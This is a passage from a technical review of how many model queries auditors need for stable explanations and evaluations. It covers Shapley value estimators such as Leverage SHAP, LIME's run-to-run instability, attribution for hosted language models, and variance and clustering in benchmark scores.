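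*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that paired sampling gives exact answers whenever features interact at most two at a time. For 50 features, 100 well-chosen queries would then be enough. An auditor cannot assume that a black-box model is so simple, but pairing often helps with more complicated models too. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) studies a simpler estimator that averages outputs instead of fitting a regression. It proves that pairing reduces this estimator's error if the output for a group of features times the output for its complement is positive on average. This is always true if the output is a probability, but may not be if it is a score that can be negative.

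The other refinement is sampling without replacement, which means never querying the same group twice. Repeats are wasteful when n is small. With ten features, 1,024 different queries would give the exact answer, but an auditor who drew 1,024 groups at random could repeat some and miss many others. The widely used SHAP library queries all the groups of a given size whenever the query budget covers them.

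### The Leverage SHAP theorem

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a sensible guess, and for years nobody had proved how accurate its estimates were for a given number of queries. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed the probabilities and proved an accuracy bound for the new version, Leverage SHAP. It is named after the leverage score, which measures how strongly a regression can depend on one observation. Sampling observations in proportion to their leverage scores is a well-understood way to solve a huge regression using only a few of them.

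Musco and Witter prove that in this regression the leverage score of a group of size s is 1/C(n, s), so the auditor doesn't have to calculate 2ⁿ scores individually, which would normally be infeasible. The scores of all groups of the same size add up to 1, so the auditor picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random group of that size. With 50 features, each size gets about 2% of the draws.

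The theorem says that Leverage SHAP needs a number of queries of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ).

- n is the number of features.
- ε is how much worse than the best possible fit the auditor will accept. If ε is 0.1, the squared error may be up to 10% above the minimum.
- δ is the probability of ending up with a worse fit than that.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated attributions then satisfy

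(squared error of the estimated formula) ≤ (1 + ε) × (squared error with the true Shapley values),

where both errors are weighted sums over every possible group, including those the auditor never queried. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the queries needed, whereas it squares the number needed for an exact calculation. Confidence is expensive, however: going from 95% to 99% multiplies the second term by five.

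"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, so it shows only how fast the number of queries grows. With the constants from the proof included, the formula gives about 160,000 queries for 50 features, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. The experiments below produced good results with far fewer.

The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal fit, but an auditor usually cares about the attributions themselves. Musco and Witter show that their total squared error is at most

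ε × γ × (sum of the squared Shapley values),

where γ compares the leftover error of the best linear formula with the part of the fit that comes from differences between the attributions. The more the features interact, the larger γ tends to be. In the loan example it is about 0.27. If ε is 0.1, the square root of the total squared error is then at most 5.7 points, but an error of that size could still reverse two features whose attributions are up to 8 points apart. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking.

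### How the method performs with small budgets

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree models so they could calculate the exact Shapley values. With only five queries per feature, Leverage SHAP's estimates were visibly closer to the true values than those of the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP. With ten per feature, its average squared error was 29% to 92% lower on seven of the datasets. On the eighth, both methods were exact because the queries covered every combination of features. Overall, the reduction was about 50%. Squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of queries, so halving the error is roughly equivalent to doubling the queries.

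In the same comparison, plain Kernel SHAP's average squared error on the hardest dataset was 11.8% of the sum of the squared Shapley values. The error was 2.3% for the library's version, which uses both refinements, and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. An auditor who already uses the library's version therefore gets most of Leverage SHAP's improvement over plain Kernel SHAP. In separate tests, pairing alone cut Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of roughly four or more. Avoiding repeats typically halved the error when there were few features, but made little difference when there were many.

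The code in these tests fixes the number of groups of each size in advance, while the proof assumes that each pair has its own independent chance of selection. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for the code too but have not proved it. Leverage SHAP's accuracy advantage over Kernel SHAP does not seem to depend on using trees, since *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact Shapley values for neural networks, found the same advantage.

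### Later bounds

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that Kernel SHAP's error eventually follows a normal distribution and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. They tested their error formula on a four-feature model, with 1,000 repeats at each sample size, and found it accurate at 256 samples. This was more a check of the formula than a realistic use, since four features have only 16 combinations.

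Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, gave the first guarantees for Kernel SHAP that hold at a finite number of samples. Their framework also covers Leverage SHAP and related methods, whether they sample with or without replacement. Leverage-based sampling did better than Kernel SHAP's sampling on their real datasets, but a third set of sampling probabilities beat both on an artificial model they built.

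Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend on quantities, much like γ, that the auditor can't calculate efficiently. An auditor can therefore know how the number of queries grows without knowing how many the model at hand requires.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, compared the two methods more directly. They worked out how many samples are enough for the squared error to be well approximated by a variance divided by the number of samples. If the model's outputs are bounded and the variance grows in proportion to n, this takes on the order of n log⁴n samples for Kernel SHAP and n log²n for Leverage SHAP. At n = 50 features, the extra log²n is a factor of about 15. Both figures are upper limits with unknown constants, so they don't show that Kernel SHAP needs 15 times as many queries, and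 the measured difference between the methods is much smaller.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to the formula, and Musco and Witter's bound still holds if n is the number of terms instead of the number of features. Including every pair among 50 features raises n from 50 to 1,275. The extra terms raise the bound on model calls, but the formula can fit the model better.

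### Estimators that learn as they go

All these methods fix their sampling probabilities before seeing any output. Liu and colleagues propose an estimator called EASE that first uses some of its queries as a pilot sample, to build a rough approximation of the model and find the group sizes where the approximation leaves the most uncertainty. It then concentrates the remaining queries on those sizes and corrects the approximation's errors. In their experiments, EASE had a lower squared error than existing estimators for the same number of queries.

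*Adalina*, from Li and colleagues, adapts in a different way. As outputs arrive, it fits a second function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it from the model. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged but removes some of the noise. The method needs a number of queries of order

(n/ε²) × log(1/δ),

where ε now means the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and true attributions (the square root of the total squared error). Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds less than half to the cost, instead of multiplying it by five.

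Li and colleagues also give the constants for the non-adaptive version, so an auditor who knows the range of the model's outputs can calculate in advance how many queries are enough. For a model with 50 features that returns a probability, it takes at most about 137,000 queries to keep the distance between the estimated and true Shapley values below 0.1 with 95% confidence. That distance corresponds to a typical error of 1.4 percentage points per feature. The query count covers the worst possible model, and most models will need far fewer.

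### Why a ranking can cost much more

People often read an explanation as a list of the most important features. In the United States, for instance, a lender that rejects an application must give the main reasons. The number of queries needed to get such a list right depends on how close the features' attributions are to one another.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, analysed methods that sample one gain per feature in each round. Let g be the difference between two features' Shapley values and σ the standard deviation of the difference between their sampled gains. After M rounds, the chance of getting the two in the wrong order is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√M × g/σ. Keeping that chance to 2.5% takes

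M = (1.96 × σ/g)² rounds.

If σ is 20 points, this comes to about 384 rounds when the two features are 2 points apart and about 38,400 when they are 0.2 points apart. Each round of the method that Kolpaczki and colleagues propose takes n + 1 queries, so with 50 features the first case needs about 20,000 queries and the second about 2 million. No number of queries will separate two features that are exactly tied. However, putting two features in the wrong order when they differ by only 0.2 points hardly affects the average error.

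An auditor can reduce σ by measuring both features' gains from the same starting group, which cancels some of the noise. Kolpaczki and colleagues do this and also direct queries to features near the list's cutoff. They found that the methods with the lowest average error were not always the best at finding the top features.

In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) measured how many queries it takes to find the top four features for neural networks trained on credit data. They allowed a tolerance of 0.005 in the Shapley values and a one-in-a-million chance of failure. For a model with 61 features, Kernel SHAP took an average of 221,114 queries when it had to estimate every feature precisely, and 27,632 when it could stop as soon as the intervals for the top four barely overlapped with the rest. The lower figure is still about 45 times the ten queries per feature used in Musco and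 Witter's tests. It is high partly because the confidence level is so strict, since a 95% guarantee would have taken roughly a third as many queries.

With few features, sampling can take more queries than computing the Shapley values exactly. For a credit model with 11 features, the same early-stopping rule took 5,593 queries on average. Querying all 2,048 combinations of features would have given the exact values and their complete order. The sampling method does not guarantee the order within the top four. To get that order, Kariyappa and colleagues suggest finding the top one, then the top two, and so on, which takes more queries.

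The choice of stopping rule matters as much as the choice of estimator. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) stops sampling when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction of the range between the lowest and highest attributions. If the attributions span 40 points and the threshold is 1%, sampling can stop with a standard error of 0.4 points, which is too large to reliably rank two features 0.2 points apart. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers tests designed for rankings, including one that keeps sampling until the top features are settled at a chosen error rate. It also gives a way to find how many of the top ranks in a finished explanation the data support. An auditor who has run out of queries can report those ranks and leave the remaining features unranked.

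## Experiments that repeat the same explanation

The theorems on Shapley estimation show how fast the number of queries needed for an explanation grows, but most of them contain quantities that an auditor cannot calculate for the model being tested. In practice, an auditor can instead explain the same output several times, with new random perturbations each time, and see how well the explanations agree. Researchers have done this for LIME, for Kernel SHAP and, more recently, for language models behind an API.

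### How LIME builds its list of features

LIME queries the model on altered copies of an input, then fits a linear formula that gives more weight to the closest copies. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) describes the method for a table of numbers, such as a patient's test results. LIME makes each copy by adding random noise to every feature, with the noise about as large as that feature's normal variation. It then measures the distance d between the copy and the original, in standard deviations, and gives the copy a weight of exp(−d²/(2κ²)). The kernel width κ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

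A formula with hundreds of coefficients would explain little, so LIME normally keeps only a few features. It usually picks them with LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. LASSO adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the formula has not yet explained. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so if a slightly different set of perturbations changes one choice, the rest of the list can change too.

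### Agreement on tumours and on sepsis

The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (number of features on both lists) / (number of features on either list).

Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. If they share two, they score 2/8, or 0.25. The index ignores order, so *S-LIME* reports it separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to five.

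The experiments repeated LIME 20 times on the same prediction, with 1,000 perturbations each time. One model was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used 30 measurements to classify tumours as benign or malignant. The other was a neural network that predicted sepsis in intensive-care patients from 25 measurements in each of 24 hours, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. The average agreement between pairs of repeats was:

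| Features compared | Tumour | Sepsis, patient 1 | Sepsis, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the tumour, the top two features were always the same, but their order varied. A score of 0.61 from 20 repeats means that one ranked first in 15 repeats and the other in five. For the sepsis patients, two explanations typically shared only one or two of their five features, so a doctor who ran LIME twice could easily get different explanations for the same patient.

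A budget of 1,000 perturbations provides 33 per feature for the tumour but fewer than two per feature for sepsis. That difference probably accounts for much of the gap. But the two models are also very different, and the table covers only one tumour and two patients.

### When to stop sampling

*S-LIME* presents a method of the same name that decides during the run whether it has enough perturbations. Suppose LASSO is choosing between two features for the next place on the list. For each perturbation, it multiplies each feature's value by the part of the output that the formula has not yet explained. It then averages each feature's products over all n perturbations and picks the feature with the larger average.

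Let g be the winner's lead and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two products across perturbations. The lead has a variance of s²/n. In a repeat with new perturbations, the lead would have the same variance, so the difference between the old lead and the new one has a variance of 2s²/n. Dividing the lead by the square root of that gives

Z_p = g/√(2s²/n),

where p is the estimated chance that a repeat would put the other feature first, and Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The auditor wants to reduce this chance to some level a. If g and s stay roughly the same as the sample grows, the right-hand side grows with √n, so the required sample size n' satisfies √(n'/n) = Z_a/Z_p, or

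n' = n × (Z_a/Z_p)².

If p is 0.25 after 1,000 perturbations and the auditor wants 0.05, then Z_p is 0.674 and Z_a is 1.645, so n' is 1,000 × (1.645/0.674)², or about 6,000. The auditor can keep the first 1,000 and add about 5,000 more. If p were 0.45 instead, n' would be about 170,000.

When two features matter equally, the measured lead of one over the other shrinks as the sample grows, so the sample size the formula requires keeps increasing. *S-LIME* therefore sets a maximum number of perturbations. Once it reaches the maximum, it fills the remaining places without testing them. An auditor would do better to report those features as tied.

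Near-ties between inputs are enough to make repeated explanations disagree. In a test on an artificial five-input formula, two inputs had true local weights of 5.2 and 5.0. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 perturbations scored 0.79 for agreement on the top four features, about what it would score if it chose between those two inputs at random.

With a maximum of 10,000 perturbations, repeated *S-LIME* runs agreed perfectly on the tumour's top four features and scored 0.85 for the top five, where two features had nearly equal influence. With a maximum of 100,000, they scored 1.0 and 0.78 for the top five features of the two sepsis patients. These runs could use up to 100 times as many queries as the ordinary LIME runs, so the improvement does not show that *S-LIME* makes better use of each query. Its advantage is that it adds queries only where the ranking is in doubt. However, it checks only the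 two leading candidates for each place, so its guarantee is weaker when several features are close.

### Removing the randomness from Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also draws its perturbations at random, and Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, found similar instability. They used a stricter version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on every list by the number on any list, so one unusual run lowers the score. Explaining a classifier of dried beans 20 times with 200 perturbations gave 0.74. (With four features per list, a single bean can only score 1, 0.6 or less, so the figure is presumably an average over several.)

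Kelodjou and colleagues' remedy is to change which groups of features Kernel SHAP queries. They sort the groups into layers. Layer 1 contains the groups that show only one feature or hide only one, layer 2 contains those that show or hide two, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers contain 30, 210 and 910 groups. Given 1,200 queries, the standard software completes layers 1 and 2, then draws the other 960 groups at random from all the remaining layers, even though it has enough queries left to complete layer 3. Their version completes layer 3 as well and draws only the last 50 groups at random, from layer 4.

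If the auditor stops exactly at the end of a layer, after 30, 240 or 1,150 queries, nothing random remains, so every repeat is identical. In tests on eight datasets, the method's linear formula reproduced the explained model's outputs about as well as Kernel SHAP's formula did. In additional experiments, its attributions also came about as close to the exact SHAP values. Completing layers takes many more queries when there are many features. A spam filter with 57 features needs 3,306 queries for two layers and 61,826 for three.

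### Explaining longer texts

When the input is text, every word can be a feature, and the instability gets much worse. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds on each of 500 restaurant reviews to explain a model's judgement of the review as positive or negative. They did the same for 500 sentence pairs, where the model judged whether one sentence followed from the other. They compared the runs by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, and by how many of their top five words two runs shared.

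| Perturbations | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared top-five words | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: shared top-five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

Yang and colleagues write that the important words become stable only above 2,000 perturbations, but their results show instability well beyond that number. At 2,000, two explanations of the same review share only half of their top five words, and the correlation is still below the 0.40 they regard as acceptable. At 8,000, more than one of the five words is still uncertain. Agreement also falls as texts get longer, and has already dropped sharply at 20 tokens. They suggest this is because a single word or short phrase can decide the label, and a random sample is likely to miss some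 of the many phrases in a long text.

The size of the numerical differences between runs is a poor guide to stability. For the reviews, the average squared difference between runs was close to zero at 25 perturbations, even though the rankings from those runs were practically unrelated. An auditor who checked only that difference would wrongly conclude that 25 perturbations were enough.

Yang and colleagues also tried an older estimator that adds the words back one at a time in a random order and records how much each changes the output. Averaging over 25 random orders gave a correlation of 0.84 for reviews, higher than Kernel SHAP achieved with 8,000 perturbations. Each order takes about one query per token, so 25 orders for a 200-token review would take about 5,000 queries. The older estimator ran more slowly than Kernel SHAP in their tests, but an auditor who pays by the query may care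 less about that.

### When the model's answers vary too

All these experiments used models that always return the same output for the same input. A chatbot may answer the same perturbed prompt differently each time, which adds noise that more perturbations alone may not remove.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold in this case. They delete parts of a prompt, such as some of a patient's symptoms, and score each answer by how similar it is to the answer to the full prompt. They compare four ways of turning these scores into attributions. The query counts below are for a prompt with ten parts.

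| Method | Queries | Attributions add up to the total | Equal parts get equal credit | Parts with no effect get zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time the formula needs one | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stored answer per combination | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combinations within a sliding window of three parts | At most 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one part at a time | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

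The total is wrong in the top row because the Shapley formula uses most combinations several times, sometimes adding the score and sometimes subtracting it. These terms cancel only if a combination gets the same score each time. Storing one answer per combination and reusing it makes the terms cancel and cuts the number of queries by nine tenths.

The last column means less than it seems to. A part gets zero if the recorded scores never change when the auditor adds it. When answers are random, the scores will nearly always change a little, even if the part is irrelevant. In the earlier three-feature loan example, suppose each of the eight scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. A feature with no effect would then typically get an attribution about 3 points from zero, which is as much as job tenure got for a real effect. Storing the answers doesn't help, because the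 errors are stored with them. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can even make the model look less random than it is in use.

An auditor can instead ask for several answers to each combination and store the average. In the loan example, nine answers per combination would reduce the typical error from 3 points to 1, but would require 72 queries instead of eight.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini with lists of four to ten symptoms. Attributions from stored answers were consistently close to those from new answers, while removing one symptom at a time gave more erratic results. The benchmark was a random draw, so even a perfect method would not have matched it exactly.

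*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Chen and Guo gave ChatGPT 5.2 the sections of companies' annual reports that describe business risks, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. The features were the six or seven headings in each section. With so few features, they could query every combination, which takes 64 queries for six headings. They repeated the calculation 30 times. Because each repeat covered every combination, any variation between repeats came from the model and not from the choice of perturbations.

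For Silicon Valley Bank, credit risks had an average attribution of 4.04, and market and liquidity risks had 2.75. These two headings kept their ranks in all 30 repeats. Three others averaged 1.02, 1.01 and 0.96, and their ranks typically moved by between two thirds of a place and one place. The results for Wells Fargo and the shoe company Crocs were similar, as ranks were stable where the attributions were far apart and swapped where they were close. Chen and Guo consider this acceptable because the order of nearly equal risks matters little.

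Their confidence intervals suggest that it would take roughly 100 repeats, or about 6,000 queries, to determine which of the headings at 1.02 and 0.96 ranks higher, if the attributions are treated as independent. The rankings are much more stable than those for restaurant reviews, partly because six long headings are easier to tell apart than dozens of single words. An auditor who groups the words of a prompt into a few meaningful blocks loses detail but may get an explanation that stays the same across repeats.

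### Explanations from 60 queries or fewer

Querying every combination is impossible for a chatbot that has just read 40 sentences of background material. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. A multi-armed bandit is a problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find the best machines without wasting too many coins on the others. In their method, CAMAB, the machines are sentences:

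1. Start with a rough guess, and a range of uncertainty, for how much each sentence supported the model's answer.
2. Draw a random value for each sentence from its range.
3. Show the model only the sentences whose values are positive, and record how probable it finds its original answer.
4. Update all the guesses and return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Sentences that seem useful keep appearing, and uncertain ones still appear sometimes because their ranges are wide. To measure accuracy, Pan and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how similar the model's new answer was to the old one. Lower similarity means the method found sentences that mattered more.

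On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, removing CAMAB's top sentence left a similarity of 0.525 with 20 queries, 0.509 with 40 and 0.511 with 60. SHAP's results with the same numbers of queries were 0.668, 0.562 and 0.527. CAMAB with 20 queries was therefore about as accurate as SHAP with 60, although Pan and colleagues claim only up to 30% fewer queries overall. ContextCite, which fits a LASSO formula to random subsets, barely improved with more queries and was still at 0.598 with 60. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP were nearly equal from 40 queries on.

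In a separate test, people marked the sentences that contained the supporting facts for 200 questions. With 40 queries, CAMAB's top choice was one of those sentences 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. These figures measure accuracy, not agreement between repeats, and CAMAB is itself random. Pan and colleagues caution that it can settle too early on a poor answer, and that SHAP or ContextCite may do better when queries are plentiful. CAMAB also needs the probability that the model assigns to a text supplied by the auditor, which many APIs don't reveal.

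*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) reduces the number of calls to the audited model to one, which produces the answer. A smaller open model, which the auditor can run freely, then calculates the probability of that answer given each perturbed prompt. The attributions come from a linear formula fitted to those probabilities.

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier adaptation of LIME that asks the closed model for new text after every perturbation. They used 60 perturbations for each of 50 short questions in which they had labelled the five most influential words. The closed model was GPT-4o mini, and the open one had about 8 billion parameters. RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.51 and gSMILE had 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. On a measure of how well each method ranked influential words above the others, RoPE-LIME scored 0.56, only slightly better than the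 0.5 expected from random guessing, and gSMILE scored 0.43.

For longer prompts, Picov and Goru propose Sparse-K sampling, which sets the number of perturbations to c × log K, with c and K depending on the number of sentences. On HotpotQA questions with nine to 11 sentences, the best setting had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for removing one sentence at a time. They describe the number of perturbations as logarithmic, but in the best setting for 11 sentences, c was equal to the number of sentences. With a natural logarithm, that gives about 21 perturbations, nearly twice as many as removing each sentence once. They also chose the best setting on the same questions they used for scoring, which biases the score upward.

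A more basic problem with RoPE-LIME is that its attributions describe how the open model connects the prompt with the answer, and the audited model may have relied on something else. Matching human labels doesn't show that the attributions are right about the audited model, since people mark the words that ought to matter. The method lets an auditor form a hypothesis with few queries to the audited model. The auditor can then test it by deleting the top-ranked few sentences from the prompt and querying the audited model itself.

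### Why not just fix the seed?

The simplest way to get the same explanation twice is to fix the random seed. The program then draws the same perturbations every time, so another auditor can check the work by reproducing the result exactly. But fixing the seed doesn't make the explanation any more certain. The other explanations the method could have given are still just as likely, and the reader no longer sees them.

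Stadler and colleagues note that with too few samples, a feature can appear to raise the prediction in one LIME run and lower it in the next. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that changing only the random seed could change which parts of an image LIME highlighted. The average accuracy of the explanations across a dataset did not reveal this problem.

Whoever fixes the seed can also choose one that gives the explanation they prefer. In the tumour experiment, one feature came first in 15 of the 20 repeats and another in five. A company that wanted the second feature to come first would need to try only about four seeds on average. Using several seeds chosen in advance would prevent this, and publishing all the results would show how much they vary. With a hosted language model, fixing the seed on the auditor's own computer doesn't guarantee the same output, because the provider's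 servers can introduce differences.

### Stable explanations that mislead

Removing the randomness can also leave an explanation that is wrong in the same way every time. Kelodjou and colleagues examined the version of their method that needs the fewest queries, which uses only layer 1. It calculates each feature's attribution by averaging the change from showing only that feature and the change from hiding only that feature, then shifts all the attributions equally so that they add up to the right total. With 23 features, this takes 46 queries, plus those for the full input and the baseline.

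These attributions are exact if features interact at most two at a time, and on house prices they explained at least 98% of the variation in the true SHAP values, on average. For a random forest trained on credit card defaults, they explained an average of 2% across only ten inputs. An auditor who gave every feature the same attribution would have done almost as well. Yet all ten explanations would have scored perfectly on a repeatability test.

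Yang and colleagues' main proposal has a similar weakness. They train a second model on thousands of explained texts to predict the attributions for a new text without querying the original model again. Its predictions do not change from run to run. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, they were more faithful to the original model than Kernel SHAP with 200 perturbations, but less faithful than the methods that need more computation.

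Averaging can also mislead by hiding differences between models. Bansal and colleagues studied SmoothGrad, which needs access to a model's internals and averages its explanation over many noisy copies of an image. Increasing the number of copies to 800 made the explanations smoother, but it also made one image classifier's explanations up to 1.4 times as similar to those of a different classifier.

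Some choices, such as LIME's kernel width, affect the explanation however many queries the auditor makes. The default width is 0.75 × √m for m features, which Stadler and colleagues believe LIME's developers found useful in their experiments. At that width, a typical perturbation has a weight of about 0.41. Halving the width reduces the weight to about 0.03, so most queries have little influence and the explanation describes a much smaller neighbourhood around the input. *Green LIME* proposes choosing the perturbations by design instead of at random, so that fewer queries are wasted. The auditor still has to decide how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover, and for a strongly curved model, two reasonable widths can give different explanations even if each is stable.

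## Experiments that repeat a behavioural evaluation

A behavioural score varies both because the auditor might have chosen other questions and because the model might have answered the same questions differently. An auditor with queries to spare can therefore ask new questions or repeat old ones, and the choice greatly affects the precision of the score.

### New questions or repeated ones

Let x be the model's chance of passing a particular question. Some questions are harder than others, so x varies from question to question. Call the variance of x across questions V. A single attempt scores 1 or 0, which adds random noise with a variance of x(1 − x). Call the average of that noise E. If the auditor asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score is, as Miller shows,

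(V + E/K)/n.

More questions shrink both parts, while more repeats shrink only E.

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so V = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and E = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

| Times each question is asked | V + E/K | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/6 | one third |
| 4 | 1/8 | one half |
| 6 | 1/9 | five ninths |
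| Unlimited | 1/12 | two thirds |

Asking every question four times halves the variance, but using the same number of queries to ask four times as many questions once each would cut it by three quarters.

An auditor who repeats questions should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

For some multiple-choice tests, the auditor can remove E with a single query per question. If the model answers in its first token and the API returns that token's probability, the auditor can read x from it. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, and many APIs don't return the probabilities.

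Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeats, partly because it can bias the score. It also may not make the score more precise. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and x is again spread evenly. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every x becomes 0 or 1. E falls to zero, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single pass is therefore no more precise than before, and repeats can no longer improve it.

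How much repeats help also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the test's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, the formula omits V because the questions are fixed. In Miller's example, asking 200 questions five times each gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.4 for generalized accuracy.

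The balance between V and E can differ even between tests with the same average score. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, their results varied more between attempts at the same question and less between questions. An auditor would therefore gain more precision from repeating questions on the fallacies test and from adding new questions on the tables test.

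### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which questions about the same passage are not. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two questions' scores, s̄ is the overall average and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the variance rises. The correction tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP and nearly doubled it on a maths test that translates each problem into several languages. On another reading test it added only about 10%.

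Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing the same number of questions from fewer sources. The maths test GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval was still about plus or minus 7 points and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

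For m questions per source, the textbook rule says that grouping multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, which gives a factor of 2.8 for groups of ten. The measured factor was 3.5, because the comparison sample used so many of the available templates that it was unusually precise. Allowing for this brought the prediction to 3.49.

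The error is hard to correct afterwards if there are few groups. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, builds artificial samples by redrawing whole groups from the data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 problems came from two repositories. They never contained it when all 40 came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

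An auditor can use other models' public results to predict how much precision is lost by drawing problems from a few repositories instead of at random. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench to predict this loss for 119 others, and came within 3% of the typical value for samples from two or more repositories. Predictions based on three submissions were nearly as accurate. Forty problems from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

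### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models is more precise if both answer the same questions, and this requires no extra queries. If x has the same variance V for both models and the two models' values of x have correlation r, the choice of questions contributes 2V(1 − r) to the variance of the difference instead of 2V. The correlation is usually positive because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

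Miller also gives a formula for planning the comparison. Let W be the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' chances of passing, let E₁ and E₂ be the two models' answer noise, and let δ be the smallest average difference worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (W + E₁/K + E₂/K)/δ²

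questions. With W at 1/9, no answer noise and a δ of 3 points, n is 969, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. (Miller bases the 1/9 on a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation actually gives 1/12, or 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9.)

Answer noise means the comparison needs many more questions. If E₁ and E₂ are both 1/6 and the auditor asks each question once, n rises to about 3,900. With only 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points. Asking each question ten times reduces this to about 7.5 points, but spending the same 1,980 queries on different questions would reduce it to 4.2 points.

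### Tests with few questions

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests have too few questions for this approximation to be reliable. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true pass rates, using between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

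The problem is easiest to see when a model passes nearly everything. These are the 95% intervals for a test with 20 questions:

| Questions passed | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true pass rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that pass rate. The Bayesian method initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. After s passes and f failures, the distribution for the true pass rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

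Bowyer and colleagues drew the true pass rates in their main simulations from the same flat distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. When they tried other distributions, its intervals still generally contained the true pass rate at least as often as the normal-approximation intervals did.

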